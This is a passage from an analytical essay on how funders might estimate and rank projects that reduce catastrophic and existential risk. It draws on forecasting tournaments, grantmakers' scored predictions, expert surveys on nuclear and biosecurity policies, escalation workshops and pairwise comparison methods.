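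Simple rules are also hard to beat on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on it. On the benchmark's market questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer, so they can simply copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Two came close, including the superforecasters' median. People estimating how much a project raises the odds of survival have no market price or past trend to copy.

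### Weighting people by their record

Suppose a funder asks a panel how likely a catastrophe is and gives more weight to panelists with better records. If w is a panelist's weight and r is that person's estimate, then

weighted average = ordinary average of r + covariance of w and r ÷ average of w.

The covariance measures whether people with larger weights tend to give higher or lower estimates. In the tournament, the correlation between short-run accuracy and the estimate was close to zero for every long-run risk. If the weights follow accuracy and the correlation is zero, the covariance term disappears, and the funder gets the same answer as from weighting everyone equally. The weighted result would also be less stable than the equally weighted one, because it would depend on fewer people.

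Forecasting skill may still help with long-run questions despite the missing correlation. If inaccurate people overestimate a risk as often as they underestimate it, accurate people could be much closer to the truth and still have the same average estimate. A better test would be whether the most accurate participants agree with each other more than the rest do. The record also covers only 38 questions, so luck would hide a modest correlation.

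Karger offers a more basic reason. He found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made nearly the same short-run forecasts, so events up to 2024 could not show which group was right. He points out that a flat line and an exponential curve look alike near the start.

Even a strong correlation would help only to estimate the baseline risk, not the share of it that a project removes. In the Active Site trial, the superforecasters predicted success rates much more accurately than the virologists did, but predicted the effect of the language models barely more accurately. A funder can reasonably use forecasting records to keep careless people off a panel, since the public sample did much worse, but the records so far give little basis for choosing among the careful people who remain.

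More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Such questions are at least clear enough to score. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, including three pages on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more, but found that many were too vague to judge and that information about the outcome was often hard to find.

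### Yes-or-no questions and extreme events

The statistician and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks that records of this kind say nothing about extreme events, however long they get. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, distinguish the probability that a disaster exceeds some size from the harm to expect from disasters above that size. Let K be a threshold, such as 10 million deaths, and P(x) the probability that deaths exceed x. The expected deaths from disasters above the threshold are

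K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over all x above K,

where the sum is an integral. Someone who multiplies the probability by the threshold gets only the first term.

The second term can be much larger. In many kinds of disaster, the probability of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of 10^α each time the size grows tenfold. The number α is called the tail index, and a low value means that very large disasters are relatively common. If α is above 1, the full sum is

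K × P(K) × α ÷ (α − 1).

If a war that kills more than 10 million people has a 1% chance of happening, the first term is 100,000 expected deaths. The full figure is 200,000 if α is 2, and 1.1 million if α is 1.1. Two forecasters could therefore give the same probability on the yes-or-no question, and earn the same score, while their views imply expected death tolls that differ more than fivefold.

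Taleb and colleagues estimate that α is well below 1 for pandemics and wars, which makes the sum infinite. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true figure is finite, though it can still be very large. With an α of 0.5 and a limit of 8 billion deaths, the war in the example has an expected toll of about 5.6 million, 56 times the first term.

The paper is a reply to Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, and his coauthors Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers. According to Taleb and colleagues, Tetlock's group called the choice between yes-or-no forecasts and full distributions a false dichotomy, and argued that tournament forecasts can provide information about extreme risks. The formula partly supports this argument. Its second term is built from yes-or-no probabilities at higher thresholds, so a forecaster who was accurate about 10 million, 100 million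 and a billion deaths would have described most of the distribution. But forecasters build their records at the low thresholds, because the high ones are almost never crossed.

A survival gain is less exposed to this objection than an estimate of lives saved, because it is a difference between two probabilities of a yes-or-no event. But extinction is at the far end of the distribution, so its probability still depends on the shape of the tail. The tournament's experts thought a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction six times as likely. Extinction would kill ten times as many people as a catastrophe at the 10% threshold, so the experts' medians imply an α of about 0.5 and the superforecasters' about 0.95. This calculation is rough, since extinction may come about in ways that smaller disasters do not, but it suggests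 that the groups disagree about the tail as well as about how often disasters happen. Accurate forecasts of smaller disasters would not settle the disagreement about the tail.

Taleb and colleagues also ask what practical difference it would make to refine the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Such a change usually matters very little for ranking projects, because it raises the estimated gain of every project against that conflict by 13%, while the guesses about what each project achieves could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

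The two sides disagree less about existential risk than the tone of the exchange suggests. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for the outcome are hard to find. Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, acknowledge in their 2025 paper on the tournament that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

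### What grantmakers have scored

Grantmakers know their projects far better than tournament forecasters do, and a few have checked their own predictions. Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to the write-up, each with a probability and a date, and later mark them true or false.

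*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzes 2,850 predictions by Open Philanthropy staff, of which 1,345 had come due and 743 had been scored true or false. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated over most of the range. Those of 10% or less averaged 6% and came true 12% of the time. Those above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of them.

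The average Brier score was 0.217. Giving every prediction a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, since about half of them came true. The score breaks down as

0.217 = 0.250 + 0.004 − 0.037,

where 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration and 0.037 is the credit for telling apart the events that happened and those that didn't. The most credit anyone could have earned was 0.25. The staff therefore knew roughly how uncertain they were, but were not very good at saying which grants would meet their goals. Untrained first-year participants in an earlier forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, though on different questions. Prieto notes that staff made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes, and he isn't sure that spending longer would be worth it.

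The scores have some weaknesses. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have judged unclear cases leniently. Almost half of the predictions due had no true-or-false score, often because staff waited to score them until a grant came up for renewal, and these may differ from the scored ones. Long-range predictions were as accurate as short-range ones, but staff may have avoided long-range questions that looked hard.

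The larger limitation is that the predicted outcomes could occur even if a grant raised existential risk. One prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 2018. Others gave an 80% chance that the foundation would want to renew a grant, and a 75% chance that an expert it trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A training program for AI safety researchers could achieve outcomes like these and still raise existential risk if its graduates went on to speed up dangerous research.

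The record also contains too few predictions to test probabilities as small as most survival gains. If all 743 scored predictions had been about events with a true probability of one basis point (0.01%), the expected number of those events to occur would be 0.07.

GiveWell has better data on the results of its grants. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too pessimistic about unlikely outcomes and slightly too optimistic about likely ones. For instance, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those outcomes happened. GiveWell and its grantees also often underestimated how long things would take.

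Some of GiveWell's forecasts come closer to measuring impact. For a water-treatment program, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate of cost-effectiveness would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. There was not enough new data by then to update the estimate, so nobody could score the forecast. Even a successful forecast would have shown only that GiveWell had predicted its own later estimate. Still, that estimate would have drawn on data from the program, whereas a funder of existential-risk projects has no comparable data on the risk itself.

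Milestone records can still improve one part of an estimate. If a project's survival gain is calculated as its chance of delivering what it promises times the risk that success would remove, a funder can use its own record to correct the chance of delivery. At Open Philanthropy, predictions between 70% and 80% came true slightly less than 70% of the time, so the correction would lower a typical gain by less than a tenth. It would double the gain for a long shot with a stated 6% chance. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about how much risk a successful project removes, and grantmakers' milestone records don't help reduce that uncertainty.

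## Surveys asking experts how much specific policies reduce catastrophic risk

Researchers have tried to estimate how much risk a successful project removes by asking experts how much particular policies would lower the probability of a catastrophe. In a large survey of experts and superforecasters on nuclear war, they also asked how much $500 million would raise each policy's chance of adoption, which lets readers calculate a cost per basis point of risk reduction. For the two most popular policies, that cost is about $33 million to $40 million based on the experts' answers and $417 million to $1.7 billion based on the superforecasters'. Such surveys show what informed people believe and which assumptions drive their beliefs, but not what the policies would actually do.

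### Six nuclear policies

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the survey together. Participants answered questions about nuclear risk in spring 2024 and about policies to reduce it that summer. The median participant spent nine hours on the two rounds.

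Respondents estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A sample of 401 members of the public gave 10%.

All participants then judged the same six policies:

- a secure network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk in a crisis
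- "failsafe reviews", in which each of those states looks for ways its weapons might go off by accident or because of a false alarm, and plans how to prevent them
- an agreement among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on assessing AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses
- ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty by all nuclear-armed states
- an end to the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike
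- a treaty to stop production of material for bombs, signed by the five permanent members, India and Pakistan

The table shows the median answers. "Cut" is the relative risk reduction if governments carry out the policy. "Adoption" is the chance that they do so, first without and then with $500 million given to a nonprofit that campaigns for the policy.

| Policy | Experts: cut | Experts: adoption | Superforecasters: cut | Superforecasters: adoption |
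|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% | 15% → 25% | 15% | 10% → 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 15% → 30% | 10% | 7% → 10% |
| AI agreement | 20% | 20% → 30% | 7% | 9% → 12% |
| Test ban | 10% | 6.5% → 10% | 5% | 5% → 7% |
| End of sole authority | 10% | 10% → 20% | 3% | 4% → 5% |
| Bomb-material treaty | 9% | 5% → 6.5% | 3% | 5% → 9% |
| All six together | 50% | | 42% | |

Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the change in risk that a policy would cause. For example, an arms treaty between Russia and the United States might lower the risk by shrinking their arsenals, and it would also be a sign that the two countries were getting on better. Participants were supposed to count the effect of smaller arsenals and ignore what the treaty implied about relations. This is the right question for a funder, though nobody can tell how well participants separated the two.

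The experts and superforecasters also estimated the effect of all six policies together, which can be compared with their estimates for each policy. If each policy removed its stated share of whatever risk the others left, the experts' medians would imply that all six together cut the risk by 65%, but the experts estimated 50%. They apparently think the policies overlap, as the network and the reviews do when both guard against false alarms. The superforecasters' medians imply a 36% cut, slightly less than the 42% they estimated.

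### What $500 million would buy

The reduction in risk from funding a campaign is

gain = baseline risk × share of the risk that the policy removes × rise in the chance of adoption.

For the experts' view of the crisis network, this is 5% × 25% × 10 percentage points, or 12.5 basis points. Dividing $500 million by 12.5 gives $40 million per basis point of nuclear catastrophe risk, not extinction risk.

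| Policy | Experts: gain (basis points) | Experts: cost per basis point | Superforecasters: gain (basis points) | Superforecasters: cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failsafe reviews | 15 | $33 million | 0.3 | $1.7 billion |
| Crisis network | 12.5 | $40 million | 1.2 | $417 million |
| AI agreement | 10 | $50 million | 0.21 | $2.4 billion |
| End of sole authority | 5 | $100 million | 0.03 | $17 billion |
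| Test ban | 1.75 | $286 million | 0.1 | $5 billion |
| Bomb-material treaty | 0.7 | $741 million | 0.12 | $4.2 billion |

Both groups think the network would reduce the risk more than the reviews if governments adopted it. By the superforecasters' figures, funding the network also gives four times as much risk reduction for the money. By the experts' figures, funding the reviews gives more, because it raises their chance of adoption by 15 percentage points, compared with 10 for the network. With the experts' other numbers unchanged, the reviews lead only if funding raises their chance of adoption by more than 12.5 points.

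The formula also shows where the two groups disagree. The superforecasters' price for the network is about ten times the experts'. A factor of 5 comes from the baseline risk, 1.7 from the policy's effect and 1.25 from the power of money. Their price for the reviews is 50 times the experts', with a factor of 5 from the baseline risk, 2 from the policy's effect and 5 from the power of money. Even if the groups agreed on how likely a nuclear catastrophe is, their prices for the reviews would still differ tenfold.

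Participants' written reasons explain some of this. Those who were optimistic about adoption thought the reviews were uncontroversial and would let governments show they were responsible. Pessimists doubted that North Korea or Israel would take part. Those who expected little benefit thought accidents contribute little to the total risk, and noted that nuclear-armed states already carry out their own reviews. Of the three factors in the formula, adoption is the easiest to learn about, since a funder can see whether governments respond to a small campaign before paying for a large one.

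A policy that is likely to be adopted isn't necessarily a good one to fund. Ten of the experts estimated that a plan for regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China would cut the risk by 25% and had a 45% chance of adoption, or 55% with funding. If the baseline risk is 5%, funding the plan would reduce it by 12.5 basis points, the same as for the network, even though the talks are three times as likely to happen without funding. Ten people are too few to support a ranking, and Williams and colleagues advise caution with all such results for particular conflicts.

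The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of every policy. When participants estimated a policy's effect, they assumed that work on it would begin at once, but when they estimated its chance of adoption, they allowed three more years. A policy that starts three years later has less time to prevent a war before 2045.

### When the order depends on the arithmetic

The calculation multiplies the median answers to three questions, which isn't the same as taking the median of each expert's product. Suppose three experts put the baseline risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and think a policy would cut it by 50%, 25% and 0%, respectively. Their absolute reductions are 50, 125 and 0 basis points, so the median is 50. Multiplying the median baseline (5%) by the median cut (25%) gives 125 basis points.

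Williams and colleagues also report the median of participants' own absolute reductions. For the experts these are 85 basis points for the network and 50 for the reviews, compared with 125 and 100 from multiplying the medians. They also report the median ratio between each person's two adoption estimates, which is 1.4 for the network and 1.5 for the reviews. Applied to the 15% chance of adoption without funding, these ratios give rises of 6 and 7.5 points. A funder could combine these figures in four ways:

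| Experts' figures used | Network (basis points) | Reviews (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cut, difference between adoption medians | 12.5 | 15 |
| Absolute cut, difference between adoption medians | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Relative cut, median funding ratio | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Absolute cut, median funding ratio | 5.1 | 3.8 |

The reviews come out ahead only in the first row. Both groups also put the network first when Williams and colleagues asked which policies should receive the $500 million, taking into account a policy's effect, its chances and the difference that money would make. Among the experts, the network's average rank out of nine policies was 2.9, compared with 3.5 for the reviews. The experts' apparent preference for reviews is therefore probably an artifact of multiplying medians. It is sounder to multiply each person's own answers first and then pool the products.

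The participants do seem to have considered what money could change. For example, 39% of the experts placed the AI agreement among the top three policies they wanted adopted, but 52% placed it among the top three for funding. The test ban fell from 41% for adoption to 28% for funding.

Multiplying medians is most misleading when many respondents expect no effect. For the bomb-material treaty, multiplying the experts' medians gives a reduction of 45 basis points if governments sign it, but the median of their individual absolute reductions is 1 basis point. Assuming the same rise in the chance of adoption, using the lower figure raises the cost per basis point from $741 million to $33 billion.

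A median can also hide disagreement about whether a policy helps. Ending the president's sole authority came fourth in the experts' calculation, but last of the six when they ranked policies for funding. About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought ending it would increase the risk, because it would slow the American response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible. Nobody in either group thought the network or the reviews would increase the risk. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a later Belfer Center article from the survey, likewise calls crisis communication the most promising option in its abstract, and ending sole authority relatively less important.

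Estimates within each group differ much more than the top two policies do. The middle half of the experts thought the network would remove between 2 and 440 basis points of risk. If funding raises its chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, the cost per basis point is between $11 million and $2.5 billion. For the middle half of the superforecasters, the cost is between $96 million and $3.1 billion if funding raises the chance by 8 percentage points.

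The answers also depend on who took part and what they were asked. Few participants came from Eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards reducing nuclear forces, while some experts believe that stronger arsenals would deter war. More experienced experts tended to expect less from the policies, but this doesn't show that they were right. People who were better at predicting the other experts' answers did not differ significantly from the rest in how well they thought the policies would work.

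### From 10 million deaths to extinction

Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. They did not ask separately about the very largest nuclear wars, which could kill far more than 10 million people, and much of the benefit of preventing nuclear war may come from preventing those.

The 2022 tournament allows a very rough conversion between nuclear catastrophe risk and extinction risk. Its nuclear experts gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.5% chance that they would cause extinction, a ratio of 16 to 1. The superforecasters gave 4% and 0.07%, or 57 to 1. If these ratios also hold until 2045, and a policy cuts the risk of nuclear wars of every size by the same proportion, then removing one basis point of extinction risk means removing at least 16 basis points of nuclear catastrophe risk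 by the experts' estimates and at least 57 by the superforecasters'. The true ratios must be higher, because a war that kills 10 million people is more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity.

On these assumptions, the network costs at least $640 million per basis point of extinction risk averted using the experts' estimates, which is within the range that Linch suggested paying. Using the superforecasters' estimates, it costs at least $24 billion, far above the $3 billion at which Nuño Sempere would reject a project. The cost per basis point of existential risk averted could be lower, since a nuclear war might also ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

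In a 2005 survey described by Williams and colleagues, 79 specialists in nonproliferation and national security gave a median probability of 20% to a nuclear attack within ten years. None took place. A 20% estimate implies an 80% chance of no attack, and a 2% estimate implies a 98% chance, so the outcome favors the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.2. It provides no evidence on whether any policy helped prevent an attack.

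### What a conditional forecast measures

Many surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is if some event happens and if it doesn't. The difference between the two answers is usually much larger than the gain from preventing the event. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) puts the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3%. This rises to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1% if it does not.

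The overall estimate of 1.3% should be an average of the estimates with and without deployment, weighted by how likely deployment is, which implies about a 9% chance of deployment. Preventing deployment entirely would therefore lower the risk from 1.3% to 1.1%, or 20 basis points. A campaign against deployment would overstate its effect if it claimed the whole 230-basis-point difference between the two estimates. Even 20 basis points may be too much, because the United States is more likely to deploy the weapons when relations are already bad, and stopping the deployment would not repair them.

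Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. In the first round of the 2024 nuclear survey, about a third of participants gave at least one answer that was logically impossible or contradicted their written reasoning. Some, for instance, thought a catastrophe would become more likely both if an event happened and if it did not. Williams and colleagues dropped these answers, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

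### Safeguards against human-caused epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters similar questions. The questions concerned the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The table shows the experts' medians.

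| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes safeguards on AI and on orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. The AI safeguards were keeping the most advanced models proprietary and protecting them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. The safeguard on orders was a legal requirement for companies that make the material to screen customers and their orders.

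The safeguards reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 85 basis points, or about two-thirds. The paper's abstract includes the 1.5% and 0.4% figures but not the 1.25%, so a reader could easily subtract 0.4% from 1.5% and get 110 basis points by mistake. The 0.4% is for all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from AI companies and how much from DNA suppliers.

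The 85-basis-point reduction applies only if AI gives non-experts this ability. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk in that scenario at 1.25% can give the scenario at most a 24% chance, because 24% of 1.25% is 0.3%. The expected reduction from the safeguards in that scenario is then at most about 20 basis points, or 24% of 85. A funder can't calculate a cost per basis point from these medians, because they don't include costs or estimates of how much a grant would raise the chance of adoption. Comparing them with the nuclear policies would also require adjusting for the lower death toll and for a period of one year instead of about twenty.

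One of the conditions has already been met: the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants had expected this only after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters about such an outbreak, the median was still 0.3%, even before the forecasters learned that language models had not helped novices in the laboratory trial. The comparison is loose because the participants and exact questions differed, but it suggests that people may change their estimates less than they predict when an imagined event happens. If so, the experts may also have overstated the danger in the influenza scenario and the benefit of the safeguards.

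### Escalation step by step

In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) tried breaking the problem into smaller steps. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held three workshops on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people.

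Participants estimated the chance that a crisis at one level would escalate to the next. The levels above the initial crisis were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants could also add jumps that skipped levels. They discussed the crises together but kept their estimates private to avoid anchoring on one another's numbers.

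For one of the China crises, estimates of the chance of an attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the most worried participant would expect an attack after about eleven seconds, and the least worried after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Kwong and colleagues had hoped to learn which crises were most dangerous, but none of the differences between crises came close to statistical significance. Expertise made no difference to how worried participants were.

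Their disagreement about the route was almost as striking. For each crisis, the participants as a group chose five to eight different routes as most likely. In discussion, they stressed how hard it was to predict the course of a crisis. But their estimates implied that a crisis ending in an attack on a US state had, on average, a 70% to 75% chance of following the route they individually thought most likely.

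The experts agreed more about which steps are most worth preventing. For each step, Kwong and colleagues calculated how much a 1% reduction in its probability would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. This equals the share of that chance that comes from attacks that involve the step, so it doesn't depend on how likely an attack is overall. For example, if one person gives each of the five steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 1% chance, the first puts the probability of an attack at one in 100,000 and the second at one in 10 billion. Both would agree that cutting any step's probability by a tenth cuts the probability of an attack by a tenth, but that is a reduction of one in a million for the first person and one in 100 billion for the second.

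On average, the most valuable steps to prevent were the last three, from the adversary's alert to an attack on a US state. The rankings were fairly consistent across the three workshops, but Kwong and colleagues note that this results partly from the method, because the final steps lie on most routes to an attack. The form also required participants to estimate every step between adjacent levels but made jumps over levels optional, which may have led them to favour step-by-step routes. Preventing an early nuclear alert looked more practical. Participants' answers implied a 40% to 45% chance that an alert would come before the 100 additional deaths, and past alerts provide some evidence.

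At the second and third workshops, Kwong and colleagues told each participant which step was most valuable to prevent, according to that participant's own estimates, and asked for a practical policy that would make it less likely. Many struggled to find one, and Kwong and colleagues think participants mostly recommended what they would have recommended before the exercise. Hotlines were popular at all three workshops, and the crisis network was popular in the survey by Williams and colleagues. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups came from the same small field and the workshop participants' support for hotlines may have had little to do with their estimates.

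## Ranking by direct comparison, rubrics and intermediate results

Participants in the nuclear workshops disagreed widely about the odds of an attack but agreed fairly well on which steps were most worth preventing. A funder might therefore get a more consistent ranking without asking for survival probabilities. Evaluators have tried comparing projects with each other, scoring them against a list of criteria, and counting an intermediate result such as years of research. Nobody can check these rankings against survival either, but some of the experiments show how consistent each rater is and how well raters agree with one another.

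### Fitting comparisons to one scale

In a pairwise comparison, a rater says how many times as valuable one project is as another. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces such questions back to Thurstone in 1927. The answers rarely fit together exactly, so Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, treats each one as a true ratio multiplied by an error. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

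log(stated ratio of A to B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error.

The fitted values minimize the sum of the squared errors, with one project's value fixed at 1. Suppose a rater compares the vaccine stockpile, treaty campaign and research fellowship from the invented list.

| Comparison | Rater's answer | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile to campaign | 4 | 2 |
| Campaign to fellowship | 50 | 25 |
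| Stockpile to fellowship | 25 | 50 |

The first two answers together imply that the stockpile is 200 times as valuable as the fellowship, but the rater's direct answer is 25 times, an eighth of that. The fit spreads this discrepancy evenly, changing each answer by a factor of two. If the fellowship is worth 1, the campaign is worth 25 and the stockpile 50.

The fellowship costs $500,000, the campaign $3 million and the stockpile $20 million. Dividing each project's value by its cost gives 2 units of value per million dollars for the fellowship, 8.3 for the campaign and 2.5 for the stockpile. The stockpile ranks second, but it would have ranked last if the funder had relied only on the direct answer of 25.

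A rater who compares two AI projects can ignore the size of the AI risk and the choice between percentages and odds. But when a rater compares an AI project with a nuclear one, the ratio they give also depends on how they think the two risks compare, which nobody else can tell from the ratio.

The fit also can't represent a project that lowers the odds of survival, because it works only with positive values, as does the earlier correction for the optimizer's curse.

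### Two experiments with researchers

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a forum comment to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. They ranked the pieces in fairly similar orders but disagreed about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse rated his top-ranked item about 126,000 times as valuable as his lowest, while Gavin Leech rated his about 4 trillion times as valuable.

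The people making the comparisons also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along a chain of documents implied that one was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. Leech tried hard to be consistent, yet one of his ratios was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which of his comparisons were used to calculate it. Sempere had hoped to use the answers to build a shared unit of research value, but postponed this until he had better ways of asking for comparisons.

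Moss later fitted the same data to his model. For five of the six researchers, the typical gap between an answer and its fitted value was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech it was about 9, though it fell to 2.4 without four of his answers. These gaps are smaller than the tenfold errors assumed in the earlier example of twenty projects and one noisy rater. But they measure only inconsistency, so a rater who makes the same mistake in every comparison will look perfectly consistent. Moss advises raters not to aim for consistency. If they work out each new answer from their earlier ones, the answers depend on the order of the questions, and the extra comparisons add no information.

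Agreement between the researchers was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This impressed Moss, but it is less impressive given how widely the material varied, since almost anyone would place Shannon's paper above a forum comment. One participant, Linch, said he had very little intuition for how much difference a piece of research makes unless he had thought about it deeply.

The second experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), used projects that a funder had actually had to choose among. Six researchers each spent two to three hours valuing nine grants after they had been made. Five of them used both the comparison app, which now accepted ranges such as "1 to 10", and a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year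 of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

In many cases, one person's two 90% ranges for the same grant did not overlap. This would almost never happen if both ranges were sound, so the researchers were much too confident in their estimates. Some estimates were also negative, which Sempere writes "wrought havoc" with his averages.

About a month later, most of the group discussed the grants for an hour, and everyone gave new estimates. The ranges mostly overlapped, but this is weak evidence of agreement because they were wide. For a grant to AI governance research at Oxford, one researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's from −16 to 54. Most of the group thought one grant accounted for the bulk of the total value and several were close to worthless.

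The reduction in existential risk was at the top of the tree, above the year of Christiano's work. One participant valued that year at a 0.03% reduction, or 3 basis points. A funder needs that number to judge whether the best of the nine grants was worth its price, just as much as an evaluator who started from it does.

Sempere, who has also proposed prices per basis point, recommends explicit models for weighty decisions because readers can check the steps. He gives a quick one for the Oxford group, which later became the Centre for the Governance of AI. He assumes a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, and a 90% chance that the AI company DeepMind builds it. The group's work raises the chance that this goes well from 50% to 55%. Sempere's answer is 8.1 basis points, but

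12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points = 16.2 basis points.

He seems to have multiplied by the 50% as well. Readers could not have found this kind of mistake in a ratio given without its calculation, such as one researcher's answer that the grant was 3.3 times as valuable as the next best.

### Larger tests on software projects

Deep Funding, an experiment in dividing money among the software projects behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has collected many more comparisons. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) covers 611 of them, made by 51 jurors. When two jurors judged the same pair, they chose the same winner 89% of the time for general software tools, which vary widely in importance, but only 63% of the time for Ethereum's main components, which are more alike. Choosing at random would have produced 50% agreement. If each pair has a right answer and jurors err independently,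 63% agreement means that each juror is right about three times in four. Jurors who thought for longer did not give noticeably better answers, though the analysis could measure thinking time only by the gap between votes.

Proposals on a funder's shortlist probably resemble the main components more than the assorted tools, because someone has already removed the obviously weak proposals.

The stated multipliers were also much larger than the fitted ones. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, which describes a later version of the jury software, reports that the median juror called one project 5 times as valuable as the other, while the scale that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. It concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold. But jurors disagreed about which project was more valuable 40% of the time, and opposite answers cancel on a logarithmic scale.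 If every juror had answered 5, that much disagreement alone would have brought the fitted ratio down to about 2, so most of the gap may come from disagreement rather than exaggeration.

A single extreme answer can badly distort the results. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the fit, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding. The software never showed jurors the consequences of their answers, so nobody knows whether this juror intended that result.

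Ranking a mixed list requires comparing unlike things, which is the hardest kind of comparison. *Relative value functions*, a forum discussion of the approach, suggests comparing like with like wherever possible and joining the groups with as few difficult comparisons as they need. For example, a rater might compare two conferences, then two forum posts, and then one conference with one post. The uncertainty in the last comparison then doesn't affect the first two. But an error in the joining comparison shifts a whole group. If a rater overrates one AI project tenfold against one vaccine project, every AI project is overrated tenfold against every vaccine project.

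### Scores and quick screening

A funder with hundreds of ideas can't compare them all carefully. In 2023, Rethink Priorities published 20 promising projects for reducing existential risk. Three researchers had selected them from about 300 ideas in roughly 100 hours, spending no more than about an hour on any idea. They first spent about two minutes on each idea, using a weighted factor model, which multiplies an idea's score on each criterion by a weight for that criterion's importance and adds up the results. One or two trusted specialists then commented on the top ideas in their field, and a researcher spent about half an hour on each of the best 30.

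The team estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work, roughly the rate in its previous round, so it should have expected to drop about eight of the 20. Studying all 20 that closely would have taken 100 to 200 hours, at least as long as the whole exercise. The team also expected that some ideas it had left out were much better than it had judged. To check this, it would have to study a random sample of the rejected ideas as well as the listed ones.

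Scores like these can put ideas in order, but a doubled score doesn't mean doubled value. Suppose raters score two projects from 1 to 5 on each of three equally weighted criteria, and a $2 million project totals 12 while a $1 million project totals 7. The cheaper project scores higher per dollar. If the raters had made the same judgments on a scale from 0 to 4, the totals would be 9 and 4, and the more expensive project would score higher per dollar.

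| Scale | $2 million project | $1 million project | Higher score per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 12, or 6 per million | 7, or 7 per million | $1 million project |
| 0 to 4 | 9, or 4.5 per million | 4, or 4 per million | $2 million project |

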